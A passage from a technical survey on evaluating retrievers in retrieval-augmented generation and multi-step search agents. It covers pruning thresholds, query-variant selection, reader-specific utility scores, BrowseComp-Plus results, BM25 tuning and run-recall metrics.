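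Prompt lengths suggest that the method may work mainly by recognising when BM25's passages aren't worth reading. On the full Natural Questions test set, the average prompt had 216 tokens with one BM25 passage and 835 with five, which implies about 155 tokens per passage and 61 for everything else. With the 0.05 threshold and room for one passage, the average prompt had only 104 tokens, enough for a passage on roughly 28% of questions. On the others, the reader probably received no passage and had to rely on memory. With the same threshold and room for five, it received about 0.7 passages on average. A closed-book row in the comparison would have helped to test this explanation.

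Information gain also worked less well as a ranking score. When Song and colleagues used it to choose a single passage without a threshold, the average F1 over the five datasets was 0.249, against 0.274 for the cross-encoder, which was trained on relevance labels. Their method beat the cross-encoder only with the threshold, when it reached 0.312.

The best threshold was close to 0.05 on all five datasets, but it depends on the reader model. Song and colleagues advise searching for it again after changing models. They also warn that misleading passages can pass the threshold.

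### Choosing between versions of a query

A search system can also generate several versions of a question and run only the most promising one. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026) studies whether query performance prediction (QPP) can make that choice. QPP methods estimate, without relevance labels, how well a search will go. Some look only at the query, for example how rare its words are. Others look at the search results, for example how widely the retriever's scores are spread.

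GPT-4o wrote 30 alternative versions of each of the 56 questions in the TREC 2024 RAG track. The reader answered from the top five passages for each version. The table gives the average NDCG and the share of vital nuggets in the answers for each way of choosing a version. The last two rows use the true scores, which a working system wouldn't have.

| How the version was chosen | BM25: NDCG | BM25: nuggets | Dense retriever: NDCG | Dense retriever: nuggets |
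|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.285 | 0.227 | 0.557 | 0.328 |
| Rarest single word | 0.360 | 0.377 | 0.532 | 0.386 |
| Widest spread of retrieval scores (NQC) | 0.331 | 0.355 | 0.580 | 0.321 |
| Highest true NDCG | 0.644 | 0.344 | 0.723 | 0.354 |
| Highest true nugget score | 0.374 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.569 |

Choosing the version of a question with the highest true NDCG led to worse answers than choosing the one with the rarest word. The predictors also showed this gap between NDCG and answer quality. With the dense retriever, which matches by meaning, NQC correlated with NDCG at 0.329 but with a more lenient nugget score at −0.038. Still, most methods that look only at the query chose versions that led to better answers than the original question did.

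These results overstate what the best possible choice could achieve. Choosing the highest of 31 nugget scores favors answers that scored well by luck, so the 0.536 and 0.569 in the last row are partly noise. The rewritten queries may also raise the nugget score without improving retrieval. Some rewriting methods have GPT-4o write a passage that answers the question, then search with that passage. If the reader also saw the passage, some facts in its answer could have come from there instead of from the retrieved documents.

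Using one rewriting method for every question got most of the benefit of choosing a method for each question. The best single method scored 0.349 on nuggets with BM25 and 0.375 with the dense retriever, compared with 0.377 and 0.386 for the rarest-word rule. A team that can't test predictors on its own questions would lose little by using one good method for all of them.

### What to hold fixed, and when to score again

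Pruning thresholds and GROGU scores are specific to a particular reader, and Ghosh and colleagues' selection results suggest that even a reader-independent label can depend on the prompt. Zhou (2026), in *Preference Is Not Intervention*, defines a reader as a model together with its deployment settings, such as how it chooses each word and the software that serves it. Developers need this definition because changing the model or any of these settings can change the scores.

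Zhou gave nine such readers, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, the same eight passages for each of 100 questions, then removed the passages one at a time. When removing a passage changed the answers of two readers, it helped one and harmed the other 33% of the time. More often, the removal affected only one of them. F1 also shifts when a reader rephrases a correct answer, so the 33% may overstate real disagreement. But readers had an F1 0.031 higher with passages selected using their own scores than with passages selected for other readers, a small but real advantage.

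Developers can score passages with a reader that is cheaper to run than the deployed one, but Zhou found little support for choosing this substitute by how similarly it behaves. The similarity between two readers didn't predict how much one lost by using the other's passages, though the experiment may have been too small to detect such a pattern, since the typical loss (0.035) was about as large as its standard error (0.037). Zhang and colleagues found that the passages useful to different models overlapped more when the models came from the same family, and that Qwen3 models did better with passages chosen for another Qwen3 model than with those chosen for Llama. If a developer has to use a substitute reader, a smaller model from the same family is the most defensible choice.

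Training seems less sensitive to the choice of reader. Hua and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter rewriter with preferences from three readers: the same small Qwen model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 32-billion-parameter Olmo. With BM25 on TopiOCQA, the rewriters' MRR was 25.7, 27.2 and 26.8 (out of 100). However, they judged the rewriters by their rankings and didn't test whether a rewriter trained with one reader helps another reader answer.

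The best retriever may also vary from question to question. *R³AG* (2026) describes a system that chooses among eight retrievers for each question, with Llama 3 8B as the reader. *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (2026) also chooses the reader's settings, from 12 combinations of four retrieval levels and three reasoning levels. Such systems need reliable scores for single questions, where retrieval metrics are weakest.

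For a developer who wants a single retriever, the table shows how much scoring has to be redone when part of the system changes.

| What changes | Relevance or nugget labels | Reader's scores for single passages | End-to-end scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new retriever joins the comparison | Label passages that no earlier retriever returned | Run the reader on those passages | Run the reader on all the new lists |
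| The list gets longer or shorter | Label any additional passages | Run the reader on any additional passages | Run the reader on all lists |
| The reader model, its settings or its prompt | Nothing | Run the reader on every passage again | Run the reader on all lists |

Labels that don't depend on the reader model stay usable longest, which matters if a team replaces that model every few months. How useful they are for picking a retriever can still change with the prompt, so at least the leading candidates need a new end-to-end test whenever the reader model or prompt changes.

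A retriever should be scored on the number of passages the reader will receive in use. In Song and colleagues' main comparison, reranking with a cross-encoder raised the average F1 from 0.221 to 0.274 when the reader got one passage. It didn't help when the reader got five (F1 was 0.286 with it and 0.288 without it), because it only changed their order.

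## Evaluating retrievers inside agents that search repeatedly

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results, works out what is still missing, then searches again or answers. The metrics in the earlier sections are designed for a retriever that returns one ranked list per question, which a developer can score before the model reads it. An agent may use twenty lists for one question, and the early lists influence the later queries. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning and Martins, 2026) analysed 14.4 million logged agent searches and found that, on average, 54% of the terms an agent added to a query had already appeared in text it had retrieved. Replacing the retriever therefore changes the queries as well as the results.

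A capable agent can also make up for a weak retriever by searching again in different words. This may be why Samuel and colleagues found that, on report requests, retrieval metrics predicted answer quality less well when the pipeline did more of its own searching.

### Measuring a whole run

A developer can still compare two retrievers by giving each one to the same agent, with the same prompt, documents and limits. Four measures apply to the resulting runs:

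- final accuracy, the share of questions that the agent answers correctly
- run recall, the share of the known evidence documents that at least one search returned
- the number of searches per question
- the tokens or money spent per question, which is a fair comparison only if accuracy is about equal

If $E$ is the set of evidence documents for a question and $D_t$ is the set of documents that search $t$ returned, then over $T$ searches

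$$Recall_{run} = \frac{|E \cap (D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \dots \cup D_T)|}{|E|}$$

A document that several searches return counts once.

Suppose an agent reaches the same accuracy with retrievers A and B but needs twice as many searches with B. Each search returns five passages of 500 tokens, and the question and instructions add another 500 tokens. The table doesn't count the tokens the agent writes.

| | Retriever A | Retriever B |
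|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Run recall | 70% | 70% |
| Searches per question | 10 | 20 |
| Length of the final prompt (tokens) | 25,500 | 50,500 |
| Tokens read over all steps | 143,000 | 535,500 |

Accuracy and run recall don't distinguish the two retrievers, but B makes the agent read 3.7 times as much text because the agent rereads its growing history at every step. Caching reduces the difference because each prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, so only the new text needs processing, and there is about twice as much of it with B. B could also lower accuracy for an agent with a shorter context window. With a 40,000-token limit, the agent using B would run out of space before it answered.

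### BrowseComp-Plus

To swap retrievers in this way, researchers need a fixed collection and a list of the documents that support each answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides both for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard questions with short answers. Earlier tests on these questions mostly used commercial web search, whose index and ranking change over time.

OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and looked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen student annotators then checked the pages, marked the supporting text and searched for missing evidence, which took over 400 hours. After this check, 830 of the original questions remained. Each has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 "gold" documents that contain the answer. To make the search difficult, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler queries and added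 the pages that Google returned for them. The final collection has 100,195 documents.

In the main experiment, every search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. The table compares BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large retriever that matches by meaning.

| Agent | Accuracy: BM25 | Accuracy: Qwen3 | Run recall: BM25 | Run recall: Qwen3 | Searches: BM25 | Searches: Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
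| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 52.6% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% | 10.4 | 8.7 |

On this benchmark, the better retriever raised the agent's accuracy by 14 to 21 points, but the agent made only one or two fewer searches per question.

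Repeated searching made up for much of BM25's weakness. When Chen and colleagues searched once with the full question, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents, against 14.5% for Qwen3. GPT-5 still found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 by writing its own queries.

Their tests of gpt-oss-20B at different levels of reasoning effort show the trade-off more directly. With BM25, accuracy rose from 4.1% at low effort, with about two searches per question, to 21.1% at high effort, with 27 searches. Low effort with Qwen3 gave 13.4%, so the agent did better with a weak retriever and many searches than with a strong retriever and few searches. But at medium effort with Qwen3, it reached 29.9% with only 14 searches. Higher effort also gives the model more time to reason, so the gains can't be attributed to searching alone.

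A perfect retriever would help much more. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when it received all the evidence documents at once.

One of their checks weakens the comparison between retrievers. They added web pages until the collection held 9.8 million documents. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, BM25's accuracy then rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, while the Qwen3 retriever's fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. The Qwen3 retriever still did better, but its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. This agent searched less than once per question on average, so the result may not hold for stronger agents.

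### When BM25 wins

In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran five retrievers on the same benchmark with gpt-oss-20B as the agent. They searched whole documents, as Chen and colleagues had, and then the same documents cut into passages of at most 250 words.

| Retriever | Accuracy: documents | Searches: documents | Accuracy: passages | Searches: passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
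| BM25 | 25.9% | 32.2 | 57.2% | 31.0 |
| ColBERTv2 | 48.1% | 27.1 | 52.1% | 32.9 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 47.6% | 29.0 | 51.6% | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 42.1% | 30.1 | 41.7% | 37.8 |
| RepLLaMA | 36.3% | 30.7 | 40.6% | 36.1 |

Adjusting BM25's two settings raised its accuracy on whole documents to 50.6% and moved it from last to first among the five retrievers, with no change to the agent. One setting controls how much repeated words count and the other how strongly BM25 penalises long documents, and the defaults suit short texts. Meng and colleagues chose the new values using the test questions, which favours BM25, but they found that a wide range of values worked well.

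The agents' queries also suit BM25. They look like web searches, with keywords and quoted phrases, whereas many neural retrievers were trained on questions in ordinary sentences. A static test that uses the full question as the query doesn't measure this advantage, because agents rarely search that way.

*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage in searches for scientific papers. With the agent DR Tulu and five results per search, accuracy on questions with a single correct paper was 75.8% with BM25, 46.9% with the 7-billion-parameter retriever gte-Qwen2, and 38.7% with ReasonIR, a retriever trained for questions that need reasoning. The agent searched 7.5 times with BM25 and 4.8 times with gte-Qwen2, so choosing between them by search count alone would have reduced accuracy by 29 percentage points. On open-ended questions with several relevant papers, BM25 and gte-Qwen2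 were nearly level.

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave GPT-5 an adjusted BM25 and separate tools for searching, browsing further results and reading documents. This agent scored 74.6% on BrowseComp-Plus and cost $95 to run on the whole benchmark, while Chen and colleagues' agent with Qwen3 scored 73.0% under the same judge and cost $361. Hsu and colleagues also changed the tools, the time limit and the caching, so the saving didn't come from BM25 alone. In a test on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, changing only BM25's settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82% and cut the cost from $24.10 to $21.70.

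### How well static rankings carry over

*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* scored retrievers by α-NDCG on single lists, then gave ten of them to the same GPT-5-mini agent for one, two or three rounds of search on 175 questions. It concludes that these static rankings "translate only loosely" to agents. Spearman's rho between static α-NDCG and answer quality after three rounds is 0.70, calculated from the paper's published averages. The α-NDCG of everything the agent had retrieved by then correlates no better with answer quality, at 0.61. Ten retrievers are too few to make either figure precise, but the static metric was still a useful guide to answer quality.

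More rounds also narrowed the differences in answer quality between retrievers. On a scale from 1 to 5, quality ranged from 3.50 to 3.95 after one round and from 4.07 to 4.31 after three. When the agent could decide when to stop, the differences appeared in the number of rounds it used. With BGE-Reasoner-8B, the strongest retriever, it used 5.1 rounds and reached a quality of 4.43. With the weaker INSTRUCTOR-XL, it needed 7.1 rounds, about 40% more, to reach almost the same quality (4.35), much like retriever B in the invented example.

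The study combines answer quality ($OQ$) and the number of rounds ($R$) in one score, $AER = OQ \times e^{-0.05(R-1)}$. Each extra round lowers the score by about 5%, a rate that the researchers chose. BGE-Reasoner-8B ranks first at that rate. At 1% per round, GTE-7B would narrowly lead based on the published averages, because it had the highest quality (4.51), although it used 6.7 rounds. Reporting quality and rounds separately lets developers choose their own penalty for extra rounds.

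In some settings, the choice of retriever hardly matters. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested agents that find which files to edit in a software project. On 96 tasks with the same model, the share of tasks where the agent found exactly the right files varied by only about 0.04 across plain text search, a keyword index and a retriever that matches by meaning. On 30 of those tasks, the share ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 depending on the model.

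An agent can't always make up for what its retriever misses by searching again, though. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where the task is to find papers that could inspire new research, about half of the correct papers never appeared in any search during an agent's run. Follow-up searches tended to narrow to a subtopic and rarely found correct papers outside the retriever's original top 100.

### What run recall predicts

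In Meng and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20B, run recall ranks the five retrievers in the same order as accuracy, on both documents and passages. With their second agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.8 on documents and 0.6 on passages. This is better agreement than most metrics in the earlier sections achieved, but measuring run recall requires running the agent, which also produces the final answers, so run recall is mainly useful for explaining the accuracy figures.

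In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, all using the same Qwen3 retriever. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Both rates cover the same questions, and the 2.2% suggests that the models' memory contributed little.

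Wrong answers can be divided into retrieval gaps, where the agent never found a gold document, and utilisation gaps, where it found one and still answered wrongly. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of the six agents tested. With the same retriever, run recall, the share of gold documents found, ranged from 52% to 79% across agents, so an agent's queries can cause a retrieval gap. On a question whose answer is the state bird of Idaho, one agent checked candidate states one by one and succeeded. Another made almost the same number of searches but misread a clue, settled on a state in India and named a Himalayan bird. Run recall therefore can't be compared between studies that use different agents.

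The number of searches is harder to interpret. Liu and Zhu found that runs ending in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, because an agent that hasn't found the evidence keeps looking. Among their six agents, those that searched more tended to be less accurate (rho = −0.77). *LifeSearch* (2026) reports the opposite for 12 systems on everyday research tasks, with a rho of 0.76 between the number of steps and the score. Both correlations compare different models, so they are weak evidence about retrievers. To measure how many searches one retriever saves over another, a developer can compare only the questions that the agent answers correctly with both, although those will be the easier ones.

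Run recall can also rise without a clear gain in accuracy. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave two agents a wrong hint with each of 100 questions and increased the results per search from five to 20. Recall of the gold documents rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0), and the agents opened gold pages no more often. In Hsu and colleagues' system, each search stores up to 1,000 results and displays five. Recall over everything stored was nearly the same with Claude Haiku 4.5 (94.1%) and GPT-5.5 (94.7%), but their accuracies were 54.8% and 83.1%. Recall over the excerpts that the models saw was 58.2% and 73.6%. Run recall should therefore count only documents that reached the model.

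### Scoring one document or one search

An agent may need a document that doesn't directly help answer the question. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, give the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor but not her party. A reader given only that passage can't answer, so the passage's utility is 0. But the agent used the name in its next query and found the party.

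To measure such effects, they ran an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with at most four searches each. For each document the agent read, they reran the rest of the search with that document deleted from the results. Their score adds up three effects of the deletion, each rescaled to between 0 and 1: the loss in the final answer's F1, the loss in the NDCG of the next search, and the number of extra turns. Over 23,322 observations, the Spearman correlation between this score and the document's utility when read alone, with answers scored by F1, was −0.026.

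This is weaker evidence against single-document scores than it appears, because a score that is nearly always 0 can't predict much. The reader's F1 averaged 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without one, and 3.3% of the observations had a positive utility. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note this problem and repeat the test with scores from BM25 and a reranker, which vary more. On the 9,600 observations where those two agreed, rho was −0.016.

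The score based on deletions may also be noisy. Deleting a document raised the final answer's F1 by 0.02 on average, and any small change to the prompt could lead a 7-billion-parameter model to write a different query. Rerunning the agent after harmless changes, such as swapping two irrelevant documents, would show how much of the score is noise. The study has clear evidence that documents like the Lingle passage help by supplying names for the agent's next query. Names concentrated in the relevant documents appeared in that query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones.

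*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) scores a whole search in a similar way. For search $t$, it compares the accuracy of the agent's conclusion with and without the results of that search, and keeps everything from earlier searches in the prompt:

$$\Delta A_t = A_t^{\text{with results}} - A_t^{\text{without results}}$$

For an agent, the utility formula uses the agent's history in place of the closed-book baseline. A second passage about Lingle's party would score 0 because her party is already in the agent's history. The passage that first named her could also score 0, since the score depends only on the conclusion the agent can draw at that point.

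Researchers mostly use scores like these for training. *ITER* (2026) trains a retriever on agents' runs and counts a relevant document as a negative example if the agent has already read it. *Agentic-R* (2026), also trained for agents, reduced the number of searches by about 10% on HotpotQA and 15% on TriviaQA compared with the earlier retriever REPLUG. Rewarding the agent itself for good intermediate searches is less certain to help, since *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) cites an earlier study that found only limited gains.
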